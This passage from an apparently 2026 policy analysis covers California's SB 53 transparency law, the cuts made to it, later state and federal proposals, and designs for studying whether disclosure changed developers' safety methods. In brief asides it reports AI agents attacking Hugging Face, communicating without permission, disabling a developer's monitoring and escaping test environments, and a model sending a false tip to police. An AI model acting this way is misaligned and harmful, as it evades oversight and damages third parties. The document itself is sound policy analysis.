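The fourth question would give outsiders a figure for tracking part of a hidden process over time. But it could also create a new legibility bias, because a developer could raise that figure by shortening each review. Asking how experts review the changes helps only if someone can check the answer.

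Charnock and colleagues prefer a regular report to another chapter in a system card, because a report tied to a model's release could miss internal uses that did not contribute to that model. They suggest updating the report every 90 days or after a significant change, whichever comes first. The public would get summaries, while regulators and trusted evaluators would see the sensitive details. Much of the material could come from the confidential summaries that SB 53 already requires, so the extra burden might be modest.

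They acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify such reports, but think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, since regulators could later use the written record against them. That may discourage false statements, but it does less to discourage accurate but uninformative ones, such as "not yet by a factor of 2". Charnock and colleagues also warn that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own governance closely, and suggest that confidential reviews could make them more willing to do so.

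In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that much more of the evidence behind companies' risk claims should be public. She says their current claims about losing control of AI are too general to verify or disprove. Without the evidence, outside scientists also can't judge whether an evaluator did a good job or was too friendly to the company. Cotra helped write METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, so she is arguing for a kind of work she does herself.

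Her most useful evidence for disclosure laws comes from conversations with researchers at AI companies, who read rivals' system cards and risk reports to learn how to handle practical problems such as monitoring. These documents usually lack the detail that would make them more helpful. If developers explained how their methods work, publication could therefore spread hidden methods as well as visible ones. That detail might also help competitors or attackers, so Charnock and colleagues would keep more of it confidential.

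### Whether disclosure can win money for hidden work

Disclosure can also help employees argue for neglected safety work. An employee who wants money for monitoring can point out that SB 53 requires the company to cover internal use of its models in its framework and in regular summaries for the state.

In the staff-weeks example, suppose these duties raise b, the value of monitoring to the developer, from 1 to 1.5, while the test's value stays at 2. The team will then spend 36 weeks on monitoring instead of 20, which is still fewer than the original 50. If the law raised b to 2 as well, the team would again split its time evenly.

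How far b rises in practice depends on who reads the summaries. The summaries are confidential, so a developer that monitors its agents well gains no public credit for describing that monitoring in them. The developer may also promise little in its framework. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, relays a complaint from Nathan Calvin of Encode that Anthropic's compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployments. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the framework as necessary for flexibility.

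Developers sometimes publicise their hidden work, including its failures. Anthropic's August report has an appendix on how the company monitors internal use, which covers evaluations of the monitoring and its limitations. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* highlights several facts from that report, including a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. SB 53 did not require Anthropic to publish this case, but the admission gives Anthropic's staff a strong argument for better monitoring.

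Two developments in 2026 do not fit a simple version of legibility bias. OpenAI expanded its monitoring, which is hard to see, after an attack showed what the monitoring had missed, so an incident can evidently make a hidden method urgent. Trials of how much a model helps people with biological weapons produce results that are easy to publicise, but they were no longer done for the flagship models that the Future of Life Institute assessed. Publicity may not be enough to keep developers running an expensive test.

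No study yet shows that disclosure has moved effort from hidden safety methods to visible ones. Showing this would require records of the staff time and computing power that developers spend on each method, starting before they began preparing for SB 53. The records would need to include totals as well as shares, because monitoring's share of a growing team can fall even if the number of people working on it doesn't. Researchers would also need to separate the effect of disclosure from the effect of changes in the models, since a more capable model may need more testing anyway. Job advertisements and research papers are easier to obtain, but they undercount work that companies keep private. Evaluators with inside access could collect the figures and publish only the trends.

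## Whether transparency laws lead to stronger rules or replace them

Even if a disclosure law doesn't change any developer's methods, it could help legislators write a later law that requires better ones. Supporters of SB 53 see it as a step toward such a law. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues argue that acting too early could lock in policies that don't work, while waiting could leave the public exposed. They think SB 53 eases this dilemma by producing evidence for future rules. On this view, disclosure also builds expertise within the state and reveals gaps that later laws can fill.

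Sceptics think transparency laws are more likely to replace stronger rules than to lead to them. Companies can easily support such laws because they mostly require what the companies already do. Opponents of regulation can then cite the existing law as a reason to do no more, or ask Congress to adopt it as a national standard that overrides stricter state laws.

The history of these laws can be used to test whether disclosure leads to stronger rules. If it does, legislators who propose such rules should be relying on information that developers had to disclose, and not only on events that became public in some other way.

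### The bill that Newsom vetoed

Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stronger bill, SB 1047, also by State Senator Scott Wiener. According to an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025), SB 1047 would have required developers to write safety protocols before training a model, to be able to shut the model down, and to put reasonable safeguards in place, subject to outside audits. It would also have created a state board to oversee developers and banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe.

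OpenAI and other large technology companies opposed SB 1047. Eight members of Congress from California wrote to Newsom that the concerns behind it were "hypothetical", Mission Local reports. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, saying that regulation should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI. He also said that a law covering only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". Mowshowitz, in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, doubted this second reason, since Newsom would have been even less likely to sign a broader bill. After the veto, Senator Scott Wiener said that voluntary commitments "are not enforceable and rarely work out well for the public". A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which, like SB 1047, covers only the largest models.

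Newsom then convened a working group. Its June 2025 report, by Bommasani and colleagues, recommended the approach that became known as "trust but verify". MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* noted that the principles in the group's draft closely matched the vetoed bill, even though Fei-Fei Li, one of the group's leaders, had lobbied against the bill.

### What legislators cut from SB 53

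SB 53 initially covered whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July 2025, Senator Scott Wiener added transparency duties based on the working group's report, announcing the change in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. A week later, the Assembly committee proposed yearly outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the new auditing industry time to grow.

Legislators had removed the audits from the bill by September. A second analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists their changes "to address opposition concerns".

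| Provision | Before the cuts | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Revenue threshold for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Loss of control that developers must report | If it causes death, injury or damage to money or property | If it causes death or injury |
| Deception of the developer by a model | Reportable unless a test was designed to elicit it | Reportable only if it also shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
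| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Assessments of internal-use risk | Published | Confidential summaries for the state |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees and contractors | Employees with safety duties |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |

Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to technology industry lobbying. The AI policy newsletter Transformer, in *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*, cites a report that OpenAI had hired more than half a dozen lobbyists with Democratic links over the previous year. It adds that two political action committees opposed to AI regulation had just launched, one Meta's and the other backed by OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman. This evidence doesn't show which company obtained which cut, and Anthropic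 supported the bill.

State officials said that SB 53 did not require a report of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which happened ten months after legislators narrowed the bill's definitions. Under the earlier draft, OpenAI would probably have had to file one, because that draft covered loss of control that damaged property, with no minimum amount of damage, and did not require proof that a model's deception had increased catastrophic risk.

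### New York and Illinois

New York's experience supports the view that transparency laws can displace stronger ones. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, reports in *Toward a Federal Framework* that RAISE originally required third-party evaluations, but that this requirement met fierce opposition and does not appear in the signed text. The March 2026 amendment brought the rest of the act into line with California's law, though New York's new AI office may still add some duties by rule.

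Illinois fits the stepping-stone argument better, because SB 315 includes the yearly audits that California had dropped. But legislators had settled on audits before the attack on Hugging Face, since a CSIS analysis that runs only to June 2026 already described the bill as approved. They didn't need SB 53's disclosures to get the idea either, because earlier drafts in California and New York had contained similar requirements.

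CSIS found that the most demanding state bills had made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law. This shows which bills could pass, but not that the modest bills defeated the stronger ones. In California, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year before he signed SB 53, so the alternative to SB 53 in 2025 was probably no law. In New York, however, the legislature had already passed a stricter bill when California's law became available as a replacement.

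### After the July 2026 attack

On 18 September 2026 Newsom ordered two state agencies to recommend stronger rules. Kuang (2026) reports in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that Newsom asked how to require outside evaluation, independent checks on safety frameworks and a "kill switch" for shutting down dangerous models. He also wanted companies to report "a range of loss-of-control incidents". The order did not itself require a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*, 2026).

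In November the Governor of California published the resulting recommendations. Under them, the state, instead of the companies, would set baseline safety standards, and companies would undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation.

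The recommendations revive much of SB 1047 and go further on self-improvement. In an analysis covering the period to June, CSIS found that the kill switch had lost support and that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan and New York included one, but Newsom was asking for one about two months after the attack.

The evidence behind this change did not come from SB 53. Newsom's office cited dozens of incidents in which models had escaped testing environments. The public had learned of them through a victim's investigation, developers' voluntary disclosures or journalists' reporting. SB 53's first annual reports on incidents and whistleblowers were not due until January 2027. Cal OES advised on the recommendations and may have drawn on the confidential summaries it receives, but the governor mentioned only public events in his announcement.

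SB 53 helped in other ways. A Cal OES official had to explain to legislators why the attack did not qualify as a reportable incident, which exposed the gap in the law. Legislators could also amend an existing statute instead of starting over. The state may have gained some expertise too, since someone who helped write *Trust but Verify* now works at Cal OES. The law seems to have helped later rulemaking more by giving legislators a draft to work from than by providing evidence.

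Newsom's spokesperson told Mission Local that SB 53's design allowed for updates as threats changed. However, the law requires California's Department of Technology to review only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer each year. This review can lead to changes in which companies the law covers, but the department does not have to consider which incidents they report.

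Wiener now says that vetoing SB 1047 was a mistake and that he believes the bill would have covered the attack. Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law, agrees that the veto was a mistake. A former OpenAI employee told Mission Local that SB 1047 would "very roughly" have sped up state AI policy by about two years. Wiener had a personal stake, as the bill's author and a candidate for Congress at the time. The Information's *California Sends AI Safety Lawmaker to Congress* reports that he won his seat in November. Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, members of Congress who had opposed SB 1047, said they did not regret opposing it, and Khanna still preferred federal regulation. If California passes the November proposals in 2027, starting with disclosure will have delayed stronger rules more than it permanently weakened the law.

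### OpenAI's request

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, it was the first major AI developer to do so and had not supported the law until after Newsom signed it. OpenAI wanted the law to require developers to monitor models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development.

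The proposed amendment would have made SB 53 require a particular safety method. It is good evidence that a disclosure law can lead a company to accept more regulation, but OpenAI was responding to an attack, not to anything SB 53 had revealed. OpenAI was also already expanding its own monitoring, so the amendment would have made its rivals adopt a method it had already chosen. This fits the sceptics' view that companies support rules that resemble their own practice.

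OpenAI also defined the incidents narrowly, as those involving conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. Agents that disabled a developer's own monitoring or a model that sent a false tip to the police would probably not meet that definition.

Critics suspected that the request would also help OpenAI commercially. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs an AI control systems company, says the extra costs could create a regulatory "moat" around established developers. OpenAI had made a similar point in a 2025 letter to Newsom, when it wanted fewer state rules, warning that large firms could absorb compliance costs but "early-stage teams often cannot".

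The objection is weaker while SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The new rules would affect small developers only if the state later extended the rules to them, the case Kimura had in mind. They would first burden other large developers, some of which might otherwise monitor less. A Google DeepMind employee quoted by The Next Web doubted that xAI would ever slow down voluntarily. Kimura accepted that the rules could be necessary even if they gave OpenAI an advantage.

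OpenAI made its request in the last days of the legislative session, and in September Newsom was still asking his agencies how to widen incident reporting. Three days after the request, despite public alarm about the attack, legislators removed the proposed standards commission from SB 813, one of the audit bills already before them.

### What prompted each measure

| Measure | Main change | Apparent basis | Did a disclosure duty supply it? |
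|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE amendment, March 2026 | Brought New York closer to California | SB 53's text | No |
| White House order, June 2026 | Voluntary government access to models before release | Reported hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model | Possibly |
| Illinois SB 315, July 2026 | Yearly audits | Similar provisions in earlier bills | No sign of it |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405, September 2026 | Rules for AI auditors | Proposals older than the July attack | No sign of it |
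| Newsom's order and the recommendations, September and November 2026 | Proposed standards, outside testing and shutdown power | Incidents that victims, developers and journalists made public | No |

Of these measures, the White House order comes closest to being a response to required disclosure. CSIS reports that Mythos's ability to find thousands of software vulnerabilities led the Trump administration to consider government review of the most capable models before release. SB 53 requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new frontier model, so the law may have contributed to what officials knew. But Anthropic published system cards before SB 53 existed, and the final order made government testing voluntary.

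### The case for leaving methods open

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, argues that AI is changing too fast for policymakers to define the best safety standards. If he is right, a law that lets developers choose their methods has an advantage over one that prescribes them. Ball called SB 53 a "victory for reasonable voices" in TechCrunch's *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*. He later advised on *Trust but Verify* and has since joined OpenAI.

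The events of 2026 give his argument some support. A legislature that listed required tests in 2024 might well have focused on what chatbots could tell the public about weapons, but some of the most serious failures of 2026 came from agents that developers were still testing. OpenAI could extend its monitoring to those tests without waiting for legislators to update a list.

The argument is weaker against SB 1047, which would also have let developers write their own safety protocols. It would have added requirements for reasonable safeguards, outside audits and the ability to shut a model down. Developers could have changed their methods every few months and still met those requirements. Ball's objection applies more directly to the November proposal that California set baseline standards for all AI companies, though that depends on how detailed the standards are.

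### Whether transparency becomes a ceiling

SB 53 already limits other regulation in a small way by stopping California's cities and counties from making their own rules for frontier models. Congress could do the same to the states. In 2025 it considered a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Donald Trump ordered the creation of a task force to challenge state AI laws and outlined possible limits on federal funding for states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House proposed a light-touch national law that would override existing and future state AI laws. CSIS suggests that the states' experiments could provide a blueprint for such a law.

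Several supporters of SB 53 have also wanted to extend it nationally. In February 2026 Wiener said it would make a good federal standard, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). OpenAI promotes what it calls "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible protections that eventually become a national standard. Xinhua reported that in September OpenAI urged Congress to adopt "mandatory, capability-based" safety requirements, which would go beyond disclosure. Newsom wants Congress to treat California's framework as a minimum that states could exceed.

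A federal copy of SB 53 would be harder to improve than the original. Americans for Responsible Innovation notes that SB 53 relies on annual recommendations to California's legislature, which passes hundreds of bills a year. Congress passes far fewer, so a gap like the one the July attack exposed could last much longer. The group proposes letting federal agencies develop binding standards, including minimum safety measures drawn from industry's own commitments.

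The main proposals in Congress in December 2026 would go beyond requiring transparency. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), three proposals would each create a regulator that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which would apply to cases like the attack on Hugging Face. The third is Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. None of the three is law. If Congress instead passed a disclosure-only law that overrode state laws, it could cancel the Illinois audits before the first one begins in 2028.

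## Research designs that could detect an effect on methods

When California's legislators take up the November proposals in 2027, it would help them to know whether SB 53 has changed any developer's safety methods. To find out, researchers would have to compare what developers did with what they would have done without the law. Several features of the AI industry make that comparison difficult.

### Few developers and many causes

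Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law?* estimated that five to eight companies fell under SB 53, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. By contrast, the Massachusetts water study followed 517 suppliers. SB 53 also took effect for nearly all the leading American developers on the same day, so no similar group was left uncovered.

Other events that could have changed safety methods came at almost the same time.

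| Date | Event | Possible effect on methods |
|---|---|---|
| 9 July 2025 | Senator Scott Wiener adds transparency duties to SB 53 | Developers start preparing |
| 10 July 2025 | The EU publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Signatories take on similar duties |
| 29 September 2025 | Newsom signs SB 53 | Developers know they will have to comply |
| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect | The state can fine developers |
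| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents attack Hugging Face | Developers tighten monitoring |
| October 2026 | The White House and several developers release a joint commitment | Developers make new voluntary promises |

The EU's code came out one day after Senator Scott Wiener announced his amendments, so a study cannot separate their effects by dates alone. Zhu notes that the code also requires developers to send the EU's AI Office each framework update within five business days. The October commitment will complicate any study that runs into 2027. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026) describes the commitment as a path toward self-regulation.

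More capable models also lead developers to adopt new safeguards. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes several companies that added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A researcher who simply counted safeguards before and after SB 53 could wrongly credit the law for changes like these.

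Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, so a study with a December 2025 baseline could miss early responses to the law.

### The reporting trap

Researchers who rely on published documents can mistake better reporting for better methods. The number of developers they see using a method is

observed users = actual users × share of users who report it

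Suppose the same 5 of 10 developers monitor their in-house AI agents in both 2025 and 2026. Each of the five has a 40 per cent chance of mentioning this publicly in 2025 and a 90 per cent chance in 2026, after SB 53 takes effect. A researcher reading the developers' public documents would find, on average, 5 × 0.4 = 2 developers that monitor their agents in 2025 and 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 in 2026. Observed use would more than double although no developer had changed its methods.

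The same figures could also occur if use had declined. If 8 developers had used monitoring in 2025 and only a quarter of them had reported it, the researcher would also have found 2 developers using it. Actual use would then have fallen from 8 to 5 while observed use rose.

Comparing covered developers with others does not remove this error, because SB 53 raises reporting mainly among the developers it covers. A difference-in-differences analysis of system cards would therefore mostly measure the law's effect on disclosure.

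To detect a change in methods, researchers need evidence that would exist without a duty to disclose. Such evidence would also let them estimate the share of developers using a method who report it. If interviews established that five developers monitored their agents in 2025 and only two had reported it, that share would be 40 per cent. Researchers would need a separate estimate for each method and year, because a developer may advertise its outside testing while saying little about its security.

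### Evidence from people and records

Interviews are the most flexible source. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) reviews 161 studies that engaged industry staff through interviews, surveys, workshops, ethnographies and other methods, so researchers can evidently get people in the industry to describe their work. But the review covers responsible AI in general, and the few people who run the most sensitive tests at a leading developer may be harder to reach.

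Employees may also withhold information. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) warns that staff may censor themselves because they gain from a model's release or a rise in the company's value, or because they fear breaking a confidentiality agreement. It suggests anonymous surveys and private interviews. On a small team, though, even the answer to "When did you start monitoring agents?" might identify the respondent, so researchers would have to publish results for broad groups.

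Outside evaluators' records would be more precise, since contracts, test files and access logs have dates. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes placing independent assessors inside developers to examine how they use their own models. Pilots at Anthropic and OpenAI suggest this is feasible, although they left out some safety-critical uses. Anthropic's chief executive has committed to the practice, and Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft have expressed general support. If these companies follow through, researchers could get comparable records from four of the covered developers. But those records would mostly start in 2026, too late to show what developers did before the law.

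Some archived job advertisements date from before Wiener added the transparency duties. If a company advertised in March 2025 for engineers to monitor in-house agents, it was probably already planning that work. An advertisement doesn't prove that the company filled the post, and a company can give the work to existing staff without advertising.

Whistleblower reports are more useful for finding broken promises than for establishing when a developer adopted a new method. SB 53 protects only employees with safety duties, so an engineer outside the safety team who knows that a promised test never ran may be afraid to report it. The attorney general's yearly summaries will also be anonymous, so researchers will not be able to match them to particular developers.

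Some of the evidence may not exist. The *International AI Safety Report*'s November 2025 update cites an OECD analysis of 20 organisations, few of which systematically checked whether their documented controls matched real-world outcomes. A researcher with full access to a company that didn't check could learn when it introduced a control, but perhaps not whether the control worked.

### Comparing covered developers with others

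With good data on methods, researchers could use difference-in-differences to compare developers that SB 53 covers with those it does not. Suppose that between 2025 and 2026 the average number of methods used from a list rose from 4 to 7 among covered developers and from 2 to 4 among the others. The estimated effect would be (7 − 4) − (4 − 2) = 1 extra method per covered developer.

One possible comparison group is developers that have trained a frontier model but have revenues of $500 million or less. The law still requires incident reports and a shorter transparency report from them, so the comparison could understate its effect. For example, if covered developers adopted three extra methods after the law took effect and these smaller developers adopted two, the comparison would put the law's effect at one method. But if the lighter duties led the smaller developers to adopt one of their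 two, the true effect on covered developers would be two methods.

There are also very few such companies. Brookings reports a concern that developers might stay just below the computing threshold or organise themselves to avoid the revenue threshold. A developer that did so to avoid safety duties would be a misleading comparison for developers the law covers.

Developers in China and Europe are the other candidates, but they face rules of their own. The EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training uses more than 10^25 operations, while California's threshold is 10^26 (DLA Piper, 2025), so European rules can apply to a developer whose models are too small for SB 53. China requires security assessments for some models. Foreign developers may also copy methods from American system cards, which would make SB 53's effect look smaller than it was.

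Differences in capability could bias the result the other way. If American developers' models became dangerous sooner, those developers would have needed new safeguards sooner, with or without SB 53. Researchers could compare developers when their models reached similar test scores instead of in the same month, but a developer that reaches a given score later can learn from those that reached it first.

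### Looking for changes around key dates

An event study tracks an outcome before and after a date. For SB 53, researchers could count the methods developers started using each month and look for increases after the July 2025 amendments, the September signing and the law taking effect in January.

The signing date is the most informative of the three because Newsom had vetoed SB 1047 a year earlier and developers could not be sure that he would sign SB 53. By January they had known for three months that they would have to comply, so any increase then would probably reflect deadlines.

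Monitoring software can take months to build, so a decision made in October might not affect practice until spring. Researchers should record when a developer approved and funded a method as well as when staff first used it. They should also allow for release schedules, because developers introduce many tests with a new flagship model. Tests introduced with several releases in early 2026 could look like a response to the law.

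The main analysis would have to stop before July 2026 to exclude the effects of the attack on Hugging Face. For OpenAI, it should stop before late May, when one of the company's teams noticed agents communicating without permission. That leaves about five months after the law took effect, which is a short time for work that needs new staff or equipment.

### Dating the adoption of particular methods

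Researchers could instead choose a fixed list of methods and establish when each developer started and stopped using each one. They should take the list from research papers published before July 2025, because a list drawn from 2026 system cards would favour the methods developers had chosen to publicise.

For each method, researchers would record the last date a developer was definitely not using it and the first date the developer definitely was. If a company's logs show no monitoring in August 2025 and an evaluator saw it working in February 2026, the company started monitoring between those dates. Recording a range avoids treating the date of a system card as the date of the work it describes.

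These histories also allow a comparison within each company. SB 53 concerns catastrophic risk, so it should affect tests of whether a model can help make biological weapons more than tests for biased answers. If both kinds of test became more common at the same rate, a growing safety budget would be a better explanation than the law. If only the biological weapons tests became more common, the law would be a more plausible cause, but so would the EU's code and the models' growing abilities.

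The methods developers drop matter as much as the ones they adopt. The human uplift trials that developers stopped running on their flagship models would count as a loss, even if the same developers had since adopted several cheaper tests.

### Following one decision inside a company

Process tracing examines how a single decision came about. To study a company's decision to fund a new monitoring system, a researcher would read budget requests, emails and meeting notes, interview the people involved, and check whether the order of events is consistent with the law having caused the decision. If managers approved the money before anyone at the company knew about SB 53's transparency duties, the law did not cause the decision.

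Other documents can raise or lower the probability that SB 53 caused the new system. Suppose a researcher starts with a probability of 30 per cent and then finds a budget request that cites the law. The researcher judges that such a request would turn up in 40 per cent of cases where the law was the cause and 5 per cent of cases where it was not, so the document is eight times as likely if the law was the cause. The odds rise from 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43 to 0.43 × 8 = 3.4, which is a probability of about 77 per cent.

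Staff may cite a law when requesting money for something their managers already wanted. Earlier requests can help show whether the law affected the decision. If managers refused to fund a system in 2024 but approved the same system in October 2025, and SB 53 was the only new argument, the law probably made the difference. More often, several things will have changed between the two requests, including the models.

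Process tracing is the best of these designs for telling whether SB 53 or the EU's code led to a change in methods, because a document can mention one and not the other. But companies willing to open their files may be atypical, and their lawyers may withhold the most revealing documents.

### Why the state start dates add little

When states adopt a law at different times, researchers can often use the later states as a comparison group until they adopt it too. The staggered dates in California, New York and Illinois seem to allow this kind of study.

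Developers train a model once and usually test it once for the whole country, so they don't have separate safety methods for each state. Brookings thinks companies are unlikely to use different safety practices in different states, and Dunne (2026), in *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*, expects many developers to follow the strictest common standard everywhere, as global companies did with European privacy law. A developer with customers in all three states therefore came under this kind of law in January 2026. New York's law will cover largely the same companies, so it will supply no new comparison group when it starts.

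Researchers could still use the later dates to detect the effect of duties that California lacks, such as the Illinois audits that start in 2028. If they began collecting records now, they would have a year of data before the first audits, although developers will probably spend that year preparing.

Companies also come under SB 53's main duties at different times as they grow. A frontier developer whose revenue first exceeds $500 million in 2026 becomes a large frontier developer in 2027. Treating this timing as random would be hard to defend, because a company that has just doubled its revenue has probably also hired safety staff and trained a stronger model. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022), a survey of the technique, notes that researchers can make this assumption in some cases.

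### What ten developers can prove

Even with perfect data, researchers would have very few companies to compare, a situation permutation tests are designed for. If SB 53 had no effect, each developer would have used the same methods whether or not the law covered it. Researchers can therefore reassign the "covered" label in every possible way and count how often the result favours the law at least as strongly as the real one does.

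MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), in *Cluster-Robust Inference*, give the formula for the number of possible assignments. With 10 developers, of which 6 are covered, it is

10! ÷ (6! × 4!) = 210

The p-value is the share of the 210 assignments that are at least as favourable as the real one. The real assignment is one of the 210, so the p-value cannot be lower than 1 ÷ 210, or about 0.005. The table shows the test for a single method that no developer used before the law. The test is one-sided, so it can detect only whether covered developers adopted the method more often than the others.

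| Covered developers that adopt (of 6) | Other developers that adopt (of 4) | Assignments at least as favourable | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0.005 |
| 5 | 0 | 5 | 0.024 |
| 6 | 1 | 7 | 0.033 |
| 4 | 0 | 15 | 0.071 |
| 5 | 1 | 25 | 0.119 |
| 6 | 2 | 28 | 0.133 |

Of the 35 possible combinations of adopters, only the first three in the table have p-values below the conventional limit of 0.05. One exception in each group is enough to put a result above that limit.

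The test would therefore miss most real effects. Suppose SB 53 raised the chance that a developer adopts the method from 20 to 60 per cent, which would be a very large effect for a disclosure law. The probability of getting one of those three combinations would still be only about 11 per cent.

Studying more methods does not solve this problem. The law covers whole companies, so there are still only 210 possible assignments for ten developers, even if researchers study twelve methods at each. Testing each method separately makes an effect harder to detect, because researchers who run several tests usually divide the 0.05 limit by the number of tests. With ten methods the limit becomes 0.005, which a perfect pattern barely passes, and with eleven methods no pattern can pass.

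Zhu faced the same constraint when comparing three revisions that developers explained in prose with five they explained in lists. The eight revisions could be split into groups of three and five in only 56 ways, and a difference of about eight percentage points in silent changes gave a p-value of 0.13.

*Testing the Significance of the Difference-in-Differences Coefficient via Doubly Randomised Inference* (2025) proposes getting more permutations by also shuffling which observations count as "before" and "after". This is a poor fit for safety methods because a developer that starts monitoring in March will usually still be monitoring in April. Shuffling the months would treat one decision as several.

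A low p-value would not prove that the law worked either. MacKinnon and colleagues stress that permutation tests are not exact when treatment is not random or when the treated group differs systematically from the rest. SB 53 covers developers because they have large models and high revenues, and both could lead a company to adopt more safety methods even without the law.

### A study to register in advance

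Given these limits, the most useful study would combine dated histories, a permutation test and process tracing. Researchers should pre-register it, which means publishing a plan before they collect the data, so that they cannot later pick the methods or dates that give the most striking result. Many system cards are already public, but the internal records, which matter most, are not.

The covered group of developers would be Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI. The comparison group would be Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Z.ai, provided lawyers first confirm that SB 53's main duties do not apply to them.

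**Methods.** Six methods relate closely to SB 53:

- tests by outsiders before a model's release
- monitoring of in-house agents
- attempts to defeat that monitoring
- human uplift trials for biological weapons
- mock attacks on the security of model weights
- drills for shutting down a misbehaving model

Three others fall largely outside the law: tests for biased answers, factual errors and leaks of personal data. The plan would define all nine using papers published before July 2025.

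Researchers would establish which methods each developer was using on 30 June 2025, just before Wiener's amendments, and on 30 April 2026, before OpenAI noticed its agents' misconduct. They would do the same for 31 December 2026 but report those results separately, because they would include responses to the attack on Hugging Face.

Researchers would count a developer as using a method only if two sources supported this, including at least one that would exist without SB 53, such as a software log, an evaluator's contract or an interview. They could use a system card to decide what to ask about, but not to establish when the developer started using a method.

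Researchers would give each developer one score, equal to the change in the share of the six related methods it uses minus the change in the share of the other three. A developer that started using two of the six and one of the three would score zero, because both shares rose by a third. Researchers would then use the permutation test to compare the two groups' scores. They would also report how much the groups' underlying trends would have to differ to produce the same result without the law.

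The plan would state in advance how to read each kind of evidence.

| Evidence | For an effect of the law | Against it |
|---|---|---|
| Start dates | At least four covered developers started a related method between June 2025 and April 2026 | Most methods first reported in 2026 had started before July 2025 |
| Methods outside the law | They spread more slowly than the related methods | They spread just as fast |
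| Other developers | Lower scores, with a p-value of 0.05 or less | Scores as high as those of covered developers |
| Internal records | At two or more developers, managers approved a method because of SB 53 after refusing it before | Managers cited test results, customers or the EU's code |
| Stopped methods | Staff kept an expensive test because dropping it would have required a public justification | Staff dropped or narrowed a test to avoid reporting its results |

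Researchers would need supporting evidence from both the start dates and the internal records to conclude that SB 53 changed methods. A p-value above 0.05 would not count as evidence against an effect, since the test would probably miss even a large one. If fewer than four of the covered developers opened their records, the researchers should publish the histories they had without drawing a conclusion about cause.
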